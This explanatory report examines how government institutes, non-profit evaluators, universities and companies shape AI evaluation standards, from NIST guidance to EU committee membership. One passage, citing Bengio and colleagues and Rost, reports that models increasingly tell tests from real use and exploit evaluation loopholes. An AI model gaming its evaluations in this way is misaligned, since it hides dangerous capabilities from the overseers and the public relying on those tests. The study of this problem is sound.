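# How Research Institutions Influence AI Evaluation Standards

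## What AI evaluation standards are and who writes them

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. AI developers run evaluations before releasing a model, governments run them to find out whether a model could help someone plan a cyberattack or make a weapon, and outside organisations run them for either purpose. An evaluation standard is a shared rule on how to carry out such a test, report it, or judge the result.

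Few AI evaluation standards exist yet, so people drafting them now have few earlier ones to work around. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, released draft guidance with a notice titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to the notice, consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call the standards on how AI companies should work with outside assessors "nascent".

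### One test and the choices inside it

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model would help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. Someone has already chosen to test for that risk rather than, say, fraud or bad medical advice. Testers can't ask volunteers to grow the real virus, so they pick a substitute task, perhaps a laboratory procedure on a harmless one. They also decide whether the model may search the web, how many attempts it gets, and whether its refusals stay switched on. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to draw out a model's best performance, and a model that fails with one attempt and no tools may well pass with twenty attempts and a search engine. Finally, testers choose a comparison group. Amateurs with the model will probably look more dangerous when compared with amateurs who have nothing than with amateurs who have the internet.

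The remaining choice is the threshold. Suppose 20 amateurs attempt a task with the model and 20 with only a search engine, and 8 of the first group (40%) and 5 of the second (25%) finish it, a gain of 15 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is √(0.40 × 0.60/20 + 0.25 × 0.75/20), also about 15 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of roughly 14 points to a gain of roughly 44. With these data, the model passes under a rule that treats it as safe until a test demonstrates a gain, but fails under a rule that requires the test to rule out a gain of 20 points. Biological evidence can't determine which rule is right, so whoever writes the standard has to choose.

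The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Under a rule that demanded proof of danger, the companies might have released the same models without the added safeguards.

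A comparison of people who have a model with people who do not is an uplift study. Guidance on how to run one is very new: the comment period that opened with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) on 24 November runs until 22 February 2027. (The "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, describes the White House's campaign for the term, which now appears in the titles of federal documents.)

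Many evaluations need no volunteers. In an automated benchmark, a program gives the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores the answers. NIST's January draft groups the choices in such a test under three headings: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Good practice in these areas produces a sound score, but someone still has to decide what score is too high.

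Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI and argues that oversight requires an overseer who can evaluate the system independently. Once a system games its own evaluation, forcing its developer to disclose more no longer solves the problem. Rost rated all six cases alone and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. If the pattern holds, who designs the tests and how they design them will matter more as models improve.

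### Three sorts of standard, three stages

Some standards are technical documents that formal standards bodies adopt by committee and vote. The main bodies are ISO/IEC internationally and CEN-CENELEC in Europe. Other standards are set out in laws or official codes, such as the EU's Code of Practice of July 2025, which developers of general-purpose models can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Still others are customs that developers and testers follow because others do, and over time anyone who departs from them is expected to explain why.

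Much current practice comes from habit. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework, a document describing how a developer plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. Most such measures remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal duties. Software can also spread habits. The UK's government institute released its testing tool, Inspect, as open-source software in May 2024, and companies, governments and academics can use it to run standardised tests.

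NIST's guidance doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. A government agency writes it, but nobody has to follow it and no committee of outside members votes on it. It is best understood as an official attempt to establish a common practice, which could become binding if a contract or statute later refers to it. The guidance also doesn't always prescribe a particular test. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) starts from the observation that evaluation methods vary widely between fields and uses. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains that the draft sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments. This standardises the procedure while letting each organisation decide the content of its assessments.

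A rule about testing can pass through three stages, and an organisation may have much influence at one stage and little at another. The first is specification, when someone decides what to test, by what method and against what threshold. In the virus example, this includes writing the stand-in task and choosing the search engine as the comparison. Adoption begins when developers, evaluators or governments start to use the method. Use in policy begins when the method or its results enter a law, a code, an official report or an enforcement decision. The order can vary, since a legislature may require evaluations before anyone has agreed how to do them.

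The stages need separate treatment because different organizations can control them. A non-profit might design a test that every large developer runs, while each developer decides when to run it, which version of the model to test, and whether outsiders see the result. Developers already have similar control when outside assessors need non-public information. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers typically grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication.

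### The organisations

Government institutes are state bodies that evaluate advanced AI. The two most relevant here are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since October 2026. Neither is a regulator. The American centre, which is part of NIST, makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators and leads unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its mission also includes work to ensure "U.S. dominance of international SI standards", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

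NIST itself is much older and broader. It specializes in measurement, and its staff approach AI as something to measure. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, defines measurement science as the study of the methods used to assess AI systems' properties and impacts. A report NIST published in January 2026 lists testing methods and metrics among the subjects that urgently need standards, and describes the American approach to standards as led by the private sector.

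Among the non-profit evaluators, METR, in California, measures how well AI agents can complete long tasks on their own. Apollo Research, which began as a non-profit in London, tests models for deception and hidden goals. SecureBio focuses on biological risk, and FAR.AI tests models and their safeguards for weaknesses. SaferAI, a French organisation, works mainly on how developers manage risk. All five are outside evaluators, meaning they test or review a developer's models or practices without being part of the developer.

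Policy institutes write about rules more than they test AI systems. RAND is a large American research organisation that has long worked for the US government. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which grew out of the University of Oxford, is far smaller and deals only with AI.

University groups produce many of the benchmarks and much of the criticism of them. They also receive government money. In 2024, NIST awarded Carnegie Mellon University $6 million for a joint centre on AI testing and evaluation.

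Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They test their own models and, unless a law requires otherwise, decide who else can test them before release.

### The government institutes since 2023

The British government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 with an initial budget of £100 million. It turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, argued that AI companies could not "mark their own homework". The United States founded its own AI Safety Institute inside NIST the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024.

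At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leaders agreed to form an international network of institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya, the only African state in the network, also agreed to join. The EU's member is its AI Office, which, unlike the British and American institutes, has enforcement powers over developers. In July 2025 the network held a joint exercise on testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

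In 2025, the British and American institutes and the international group they belonged to all dropped the word "safety" from their names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and ministers stressed weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Observers took the new name as a sign that questions such as algorithmic bias would fall outside its work. The American institute became CAISI in June, with a mission to support innovation and to resist foreign regulation that the Commerce Department considered burdensome. In December, the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the British institute became its coordinator. The members met in San Diego that month to look for best practices in automated evaluation, and NIST (2026) reported that a preliminary consensus had emerged.

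In 2026 both institutes moved closer to the head of government. The British institute joined the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet in July, when the government dissolved the institute's former department. The American shift is informal. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, cites two former officials who said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to one of its offices. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report of a plan to transfer three senior officials. Critics fear that the executive could soften the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others expect the arrangement to bring the centre prominence and perhaps money.

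The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart has, and ABC News reports that it has no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. OpenAI, whose models the centre might test, had by then urged policymakers to give the centre more funding and support. The centre has continued to publish guidance on methods, including the November draft on uplift, so for now it seems more visible for writing specifications than for publishing results.

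Published budgets for the institutes are patchy, and several of the figures below are founding commitments or early plans.

| Institute | Start | Published funding |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | about $80 million a year, at eight times the US figure |
| United States | November 2023 | $10 million a year |
| Singapore | May 2024, from a centre founded in 2022 | S$10 million a year |
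| Canada | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years |
| South Korea | November 2024 | 10 to 20 billion won a year, planned |
| Australia | announced November 2025 | A$29.9 million over four years |

Staff numbers are small too. Japan's institute employs about 23 people, and South Korea planned for at least 30.

The same people also often work on more than one document. *Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, and at least ten also chaired, wrote or advised on the *International AI Safety Report*, which came out a month later. One of the ten works at Apollo Research, another at SaferAI, and several at universities. The field is small enough that a few specialists can easily be present whenever a rule is written, so their presence alone is weak evidence that they changed it.

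Many of these organisations have traceable ties to government, such as a contract, a seat on a panel, an appointment, a staff move or a formal partnership. In March 2026, for instance, CAISI announced a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for working with data its owners cannot share openly, and NIST expects the results to inform voluntary standards. But Carnegie Mellon also has a tie, as does every developer that has signed a testing agreement with a government institute. Developers also own the models, and no evaluator can examine them in depth without the developer's consent or a legal power to compel access. Do the ties of non-profit evaluators, policy institutes and government-backed bodies give them more influence than university groups or companies over how AI safety evaluations are specified, adopted and used in policy?

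## How to tell whether an institution has influenced a standard

An institution influences a standard when its participation changes the result in the direction it wanted. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, similarly defines influence as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with its preferences. Both definitions are causal, so testing for influence requires comparing the existing standard with the one that would exist if the institution had not participated, and nobody can observe that second standard.

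Theories of technical rule-making suggest who is likely to influence a standard and where. Most of them came from research on pollution, arms control and manufactured goods.

### Experts as advisers

In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special journal issue, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) argues that officials turn to an "epistemic community" when they don't understand a technical problem well enough to know what they want. An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, tests of what counts as valid knowledge, and a policy project.

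The process starts with uncertainty, which a crisis often makes obvious. Officials ask the experts for advice, and the experts explain what causes what, which options would fail, and sometimes what the government's own interests are. Officials still make the decision, but they choose from fewer options. Members of the network then take posts in ministries and advisory bodies, where their view of the problem can last after the crisis ends.

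A well-connected institute should therefore have the most influence during specification, when officials know least about how to test a model. But Haas defines the community by shared beliefs rather than employer, so a professor or a company scientist can also belong. If the evaluators and academics who work on the same reports also share beliefs about testing, it may make little sense to ask whether the institutes or the universities had more influence.

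Haas expects an epistemic community to withdraw from a debate if evidence undermines its causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would keep lobbying. One could apply this distinction to an evaluator by looking at what it did when a test it had promoted turned out to be poor.

The record of expert influence is mixed. Haas acknowledges that studies of scientists' effect on American policy had found slight and passing influence at best. In a case from the same journal issue, on the economic settlement after the Second World War, experts could agree only in areas removed from political conflict. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) criticises most of the later research for focusing narrowly on scientists and single cases, which makes it hard to know how often expert networks try and fail.

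Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, asks how a question comes to count as one for experts. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), she described science advisers as an extra branch of government. When an agency proposes a rule, opponents expose weak points in the science behind it. The agency then has to rebuild a plausible scientific case, or its decision loses legitimacy. According to Jasanoff, scientists, officials and interest groups all compete to interpret the evidence, partly by calling some questions "science" and others "policy".

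In the virus example, whoever persuades a government that the 20-point threshold is a technical matter or a policy choice also determines whether testers or ministers decide it. An institute with an advisory role is well placed to do this, and a company can try by presenting its own threshold as an engineering judgement. A university group without an advisory role can mostly just object.

The line between science and policy can move too far. Guston (2001), in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, worries both that politics may distort science and that experts may take over political choices, and proposes that boundary organisations can keep the line steady. Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, give three criteria for such organisations. A boundary organisation helps create things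 that both sides can use, involves people from both sides along with professional mediators, and answers separately to each side. One candidate is the Health Effects Institute, which the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry jointly fund to support and review research on air pollution.

An AI evaluator that needs resources from both developers and government has to satisfy both. If both trust it, a developer could cite its test results to justify a release, and the government could cite them as proof of oversight. This should help the evaluator most when a standard is being adopted. A university group answers mainly to other academics and a company to its owners, so neither can easily fill this role.

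Guston and colleagues present all this as a hypothesis. Their example of the Office of Technology Assessment shows how fragile the arrangement can be. Congress abolished the respected and politically neutral office in 1995, mainly to show that it was saving money. *Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making* argues that politics is more likely to take over science than the reverse. Political takeover would be the greater danger for a government institute whose staff report to a head of government's office.

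### Committees and who can afford them

In formal standards bodies, unlike advisory panels, participants negotiate a text and then vote on it. Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, studied ISO and its sister body, the IEC, which together set about 80% of international product standards. Committees there settle the scope of a standard before its details, and they don't reopen a settled question unless members reject the whole draft, so anyone who arrives late can argue only about details. Consensus means the absence of sustained opposition, and committees can overrule an objection that lacks a technical reason.

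To succeed, a participant needs early notice, expertise, and money for travel and staff time. It also needs agreement within its own country, because each country votes as a single member. The United States has several hundred specialised standards organisations, which compete and share information only with their members. European countries usually have one national body each, so European firms tend to hear of new proposals sooner and arrive with a common position.

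Büthe and Mattli's *The New Global Rulers* (2011) applies the same argument to accounting rules. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), the pattern reverses there, and American interests tend to prevail in financial standards, where the United States has the more unified institutions. The reversal is good evidence for the theory, because general American or European power can't explain both results.

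Büthe and Mattli's evidence on individual firms is weaker. In their survey of five industries in five countries, which drew 1,385 responses, most firms said that getting involved, and doing so early, were important reasons for their success. Firms that took part more often also reported getting the outcome they wanted more often. Büthe and Mattli concluded from respondents' written comments that involvement caused the success. But the same correlation would appear if firms with the best engineers both attended more meetings and won more arguments.

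According to the theory, companies have the advantage in AI evaluation because they can afford to send people to meetings for years. Büthe and Mattli expect industry to vastly outnumber everyone else for this reason. An institute's ties to government would help mainly by giving it early notice, and perhaps funding for its staff to attend. University groups would need similar support.

Büthe and Mattli reject the rival view that standard-setting is a search for the best technical answer. If it were, any competent committee would write the same standard, and it would hardly matter who sat on it. Büthe and Mattli argue that firms on both sides of the Atlantic should then be equally content. But 93% of European firms, and only 52% of American ones, agreed that standards should be developed first and foremost at the international level. AI evaluation probably leaves even more room for disagreement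 than product standards do, as the choice of threshold in the virus example shows.

### Capture

Capture means steering a public body or evaluator towards the interests or outlook of a group it should judge. In the classic version, which the economist George Stigler set out in 1971, an industry cares more about the rules that govern it than the scattered public does, so it offers politicians votes and money and gets favourable rules in return.

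Capture can also happen without an exchange of favours. Regulators often depend on companies for facts, and the companies choose what to supply. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described in 2010 how companies can gain control by giving an agency more technical material than it can process. James Kwak, another legal scholar, argued in 2014 that culture can have a similar effect, because officials tend to trust people they know, admire, or regard as part of their own group.

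Frontier developers are obvious candidates for both kinds of capture, because they hold the models and employ many of the field's specialists. Non-profits can capture a public body too, for example if their former staff fill its technical posts. An evaluator can also be captured. If it depends on a developer for access and softens its proposals to keep that access, the proposals may look independent in a count of who asked for what, even though part of their influence belongs to the developer.

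Abdu and Jacobs (2026) make a related argument about AI in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*. Formal standards get their authority from technical content, consensus and recognised experts. Companies that describe their own evaluations in the language of standards borrow this authority, even if the evaluations haven't gone through a formal standards process. Abdu and Jacobs argue that authority then moves from regulation to evaluation, and from specialists in fields such as privacy or civil rights to specialists in AI. Their argument explains how companies could gain influence through language alone, but it doesn't show whether officials wrote a different rule as a result.

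Public bodies also tend to reuse their own rules. Haas cites the Norwegian oil ministry, which in the 1970s applied its existing safety regulations for oil tankers to offshore rigs. If an AI standard resembles an agency's old cybersecurity rules, lobbying may have had little influence on it.

### Who should win at each stage

Only Abdu and Jacobs wrote about AI evaluation, so the predictions in the table are extrapolations from the other theories.

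| Theory | Specification | Adoption | Use in policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic communities | Institute strong while officials are unsure; university and company staff strong if they share its beliefs | Methods spread wherever members work, including universities and companies | Institute strong until the issue becomes politically contested; university and company need advisory posts |
| Science advice | Institute strong as adviser; university can object; company can present choices as engineering | Little difference between the three | Institute strong if its evidence survives attack; university and company can both attack it |
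| Boundary organisations | Institute mediates; university supplies science; company supplies practical knowledge | Institute strongest, because both sides accept its results | Institute strong while both sides support it; university and company work through it |
| Committee standard-setting | Company strongest; institute gains from early notice; university lacks money and time | Company strongest, since the standard suits its existing practice | Company gains most if a law cites the standard; institute and university can affect only the choice of standard |
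| Capture | Company strong through information; institute may carry its views; university freer but less informed | Company strong through control of access; institute and university need its consent | Company strong; institute strong if its staff enter government; university weak |

The first three rows favour institutes and the last two favour companies, so the theories give no general reason to expect either to have more influence. University groups rarely come first. Wealth may also matter less than the committee theory suggests. Dür cites an American project that followed 98 policy issues and found that a group's financial resources only weakly predicted its success, and that business did only slightly better than others.

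### Three ways of measuring influence

Researchers who use process tracing follow each step from what a group wanted, through its meetings with officials and their response, to a change in the decision. Maria Green Cowles used this method to study how a group of European industrialists affected the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty that committed members to a single market. She relied on the group's access to leaders, the appearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing of both. Dür writes that process tracing tends to underestimate influence, because private conversations leave gaps in the evidence and a strict researcher may then conclude that the group had no influence.

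Another difficulty is deciding how much influence counts as a lot. Dür describes a study of an oil companies' forum that prevented the EU from creating a compensation fund for oil pollution. The study still concluded that the forum was not particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions. By that reasoning, an institution that set the threshold in a biological test would hardly count as influential either.

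A simpler method is to ask people who was influential. Their answers can cover lobbying, appointments and private advice, but they measure reputation, which may differ from actual influence. In European trade policy, business lobbyists and non-governmental organisations each complained about the other's influence. An evaluator may also exaggerate its own influence if it depends on donors, or understate it if it fears provoking opponents.

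The third method compares what actors asked for with what they got. Dür, for instance, divided the EU's position in a round of world trade talks into 19 aspects and checked each against the demands of business. This method can detect influence that no outsider saw, and it works across many decisions. But it tends to overestimate influence, because a group can get what it wants through luck or someone else's work. Published demands may also be tactical, and a group that wins only 20% of its points may have won all the ones it cared about.

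A variant compares actors in pairs to see whose position was closer to the final decision. This takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons for *n* actors, so ten organisations would need 45. The method penalises extreme positions, because an organisation that moved a text a long way towards its own position may still end up further from the final text than one that did nothing.

Dür recommends combining methods, since process tracing usually underestimates influence, while comparing demands with results usually overestimates it. When the methods disagree, a researcher still has to decide which to believe.

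### An invented example

Suppose a government is writing a code on how to test AI models, and an institute with a government contract proposes ten provisions. Six appear in the final text. Other organisations had also asked for four of those six. (The institute, the code and all the numbers are invented.)

The standard includes six of the ten provisions the institute requested, so the institute can have caused at most six to appear. The two that nobody else requested are the best candidates, but the drafters might have thought of them independently or copied them from an older document. Other organisations also requested the remaining four. The drafters might have included these because of someone else's request, in which case the institute made no difference. Or they might have included them only because several organisations agreed, in which case each organisation made a difference and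 all of them can claim the same provision. The true number could be anywhere from zero to six. Counting only the two unique requests is correct only if, without the institute, the drafters would have omitted those two and still included the other four.

The starting point also matters. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that assessments of success depend on whether researchers consider the reversion point, the situation that would continue if negotiators decided nothing. Suppose an earlier code already contained three of the six provisions, including one of the two that only the institute requested. Then only one of the new provisions was requested by the institute alone. But the institute may also deserve credit for an old provision if it stopped a company from deleting that provision.

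The four rejected provisions don't prove that the institute was weak. If the institute had blocked a company's request for an exemption from all outside testing, the count would omit its largest success. The provisions also differ in importance, since one might set the threshold for calling a model dangerous and another the format of a report.

A university group with no government ties might propose ten provisions of similar quality and ambition and see five adopted, compared with six of ten for the institute. The institute would then lead by 10 percentage points. If each provision counts as an independent draw, the standard error of that difference is √(0.60 × 0.40/10 + 0.50 × 0.50/10), or about 22 points, so the lead could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need nearly 400 provisions from each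 organisation. That many aren't available, because AI evaluation standards are too few and too new.

When drafters publish successive drafts, as they did for the EU's Code of Practice, researchers can learn more by following individual provisions from one draft to the next. If a clause first appears just after the institute's submission and repeats an unusual number from it, the drafters probably took the clause from the submission. They might still have covered the subject in their own words without the submission.

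### When ties follow from skill

Governments hire organisations that already know the subject. If skilled organisations both win contracts and write persuasive proposals, those with contracts will have more of their proposals adopted even if the contracts have no effect. Adoption can also lead to contracts, because officials are likely to hire an institute whose ideas they have already accepted.

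A standard may closely match an institute's proposals even though the institute changed nothing. Haas notes that some officials seek advice to justify a policy they have already chosen, and to share the blame if it fails. But he adds that experts hired for political reasons sometimes move a government towards goals it hadn't planned. Provisions that the government opposed or hadn't considered when it hired the institute are therefore the most informative about the institute's influence.

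To isolate a community's influence, Haas recommends comparing countries and organisations where it was active with those where it wasn't, and looking at the periods before and after. The same approach works for an institution's ties. An institution's skill usually changes slowly, so if its proposals suddenly do better after it wins a contract, the contract may have helped. But its rivals' proposals might have done better too, because the government had become more interested in evaluation in general.

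The best comparison is with an organisation that narrowly lost the same contract. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the winner's adoption rate rose from 40% to 60% and the runner-up's from 35% to 50%. The winner gained 20 points and the runner-up 15, so the estimated effect of the contract is 5 points, assuming both rates would have risen equally without it. Losing bids usually stay confidential, so outsiders can rarely make this comparison.

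Researchers can also study cases where an institute loses its tie for reasons unrelated to its skill, such as a budget cut or the closure of a department. If officials keep adopting its proposals at the same rate, the tie probably mattered little. Another test would be to remove the names from proposals by tied and untied organisations and ask independent specialists to rate them. If officials adopted the tied organisations' proposals more often than equally rated ones from untied organisations, that would suggest the tie helped.

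Even these tests can mislead, because ties can make an institution more skilled. A contract may pay for staff and give an institute access to models that its rivals can't examine, so that it is the best candidate by the next tender. A researcher who starts with that tender will attribute the institute's advantage to skill and miss that it came from the first contract. Researchers can avoid this by looking at an institution's record from before it had any ties, though that record may be very short for evaluators that are only a few years old.

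## Who sits on standards committees and expert panels

Committee seats are the easiest ties to count, and on some European committees they carry legal weight. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. The Act leaves much of the detail to the people who write technical standards. For example, providers must reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level, but the Act doesn't say what level is acceptable.

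### From the Commission's request to legal force

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support a particular law. The Commission described the process in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

The Commission starts by listing the subjects it wants standards on, which for AI include risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It sent its AI request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, and amended it in 2025.

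CEN and CENELEC draft the text in a joint committee, JTC 21, which has five working groups. National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, nominate the experts, but in the working groups the experts speak for themselves and their employers rather than their countries. They settle the wording by consensus. Seven Commission officials are observers, who explain the law and point out problems but don't vote or draft.

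A finished draft then goes to the national bodies for a public enquiry. Each body consults its members, who meet in a "mirror committee", before it votes. The national bodies had 12 weeks to vote and comment on one recent AI draft, according to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Another 17 partner or liaison organisations, such as the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), could comment, but ETUC and similar groups have no vote.

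The national bodies normally hold a second, formal vote. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that AI standards could skip this vote if the enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. When the vote is skipped, comments from the enquiry are held over for the standard's next version. An organisation that missed the drafting can therefore do little to change the first version unless enough countries vote against it.

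Finally, the Commission checks the standard against the law. Its checklist includes whether the tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard then gain a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must treat them as complying with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. The Commission can refuse a standard but can't rewrite its technical content.

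JTC 21's harmonised standards cover high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, EU lawmakers chose a Code of Practice instead, so JTC 21 would not set the threshold in the virus example. The committee's membership is therefore better evidence of who shapes formal AI standards in general than of who decides how to test frontier models.

### One standard in force

JTC 21 is well behind schedule. The Commission had wanted its AI standards in 2025, but CEN and CENELEC did not adopt the first one, EN 18286, until 12 July 2026. The Commission then cited it in the Official Journal, and Digital Policy Alert dates its legal effect to 14 October, 41 months after the original request. Standards often take 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication, according to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

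EN 18286 covers quality management systems, the internal procedures a provider uses to keep its products in line with the law. It deals with how a company organises its work, not the score an AI system should reach in a test. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader set of standards, most of which are not yet published. For example, a draft on cybersecurity went out for enquiry in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives its planned publication date as January 2027.

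Lawmakers have since postponed the Act's deadlines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the Act in July, and the Council of the EU had cited the "delayed preparation of standards" when it explained the change. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Another group of high-risk systems has until August 2028. Slow work in a technical committee thus delayed legal duties for every provider of these systems.

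### Counting the members

Nobody publishes a list of JTC 21's members with their employers. The code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who else attended or whom they represent, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body nominated each expert.

The best-known count is *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. It identified 143 people involved in JTC 21, mostly by searching LinkedIn for the committee's name. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

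Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges that it couldn't confirm every claim of membership and that some members don't mention the committee online. The Commission told it that more than 200 experts took part, so it missed at least 57. With a total of 200, the business share would be between 39%, if none of the missing people worked for a company or consultancy, and 68%, if all of them did. The group sees no reason to expect a bias in who lists the committee on LinkedIn, but consultants clearly have more reason than civil servants to advertise their membership.

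A later survey seems to contradict the count. JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire in March 2025, and the Commission reports that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Two months earlier, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still in the majority. Both results could be right if self-employed and other consultants chose the label "independents", because company employees alone are only 38% of the campaign group's 143 names. The survey results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders can't check how many members answered or which label the consultants chose.

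Corporate Europe Observatory's main claim is about Big Tech, but its numbers better support a claim about business in general. More than half of the 54 company representatives worked for European firms. Nearly a quarter, or about 13 people, worked for American firms, about as many as represented civil society. The group found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, and two from Amazon. Google is the only leading frontier developer it names, and it lists nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

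Figures for national committees are firmer because a few national bodies publish lists of their members. Corporate Europe Observatory examined three of these lists and also cited a 2004 study of ISO.

| Committee | People counted | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21, from online searches | 143 | 55%, with consultancies | 16%, with think tanks | 9% |
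| French AI committee | not stated | more than half | 18% | 4% |
| British AI committee | 89 | more than half | about 20% | 2% |
| Dutch AI committee | 52 | 58% | not stated | not stated |
| ISO committees, 2004 | not stated | about half, with consultants | under 10% | 3% |

Industry has about half the seats or more in every row, so the 55% figure for JTC 21 is believable despite the weak method behind it. Academics are a distant second in every row that lists them. None of the counts separates universities from non-profit evaluators or policy institutes, though such institutes do attend. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), SaferAI's representatives attended JTC 21's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen as part of their national delegations, among about 200 participants from 22 European countries.

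The lack of official numbers has led to a dispute. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who found no maladministration by the Commission in November 2026. But in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

### Fees, travel and spare time

Someone who wants to participate usually pays a membership fee to a national standards body and then asks to join its delegation. Experts pay for their own travel and hotels. These costs are small for a large company, which can also join several national bodies if it has offices in several countries.

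Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people who had worked on European AI standards, several of them anonymously. One described people from seven countries raising their hands to make similar points, which looked like broad consensus until it turned out they all had the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for a European consumer organisation, also recalled experts from different countries defending comments by colleagues at the same company. The Observatory chose whom to interview and has a cause to promote, so these accounts can't show how often this happens. They suggest that the number of people in a room can overstate the range of interests represented.

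Time is probably a bigger obstacle than money. One non-profit expert waited nine months for access to the documents. An official on a national AI committee estimated that about twenty people really follow the work and at most five write the text, though such committees may have dozens of members or more than a hundred. If that is typical, the percentages in the table matter less than who those five are. A company can employ someone to work on standards, but a professor has to fit the work around teaching and research, and months of argument over a draft don't produce a publication.

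The EU subsidises some participants who would otherwise struggle to attend, and EU law recognises four interests that need this help: small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers. The Commission gives the consumer body, ANEC, an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union body, ETUC, €366,000, for all their standards work, not just AI. Universities and AI evaluators are in none of the four groups. The Commission's Joint Research Centre notes that the Commission's request for AI standards called for measures to involve more than large companies. The Commission has also paid for some civil society groups to take part.

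People from outside large companies can still gain important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, provides the convenor of the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. A convenor runs the group's meetings and judges when it has reached consensus. James Davenport, a University of Bath academic, convenes the working group on data and bias. In his slides for a talk, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, he asked for more input on data governance and told listeners to seek nomination by their national body. The group was evidently short of academics and welcomed those at the talk.

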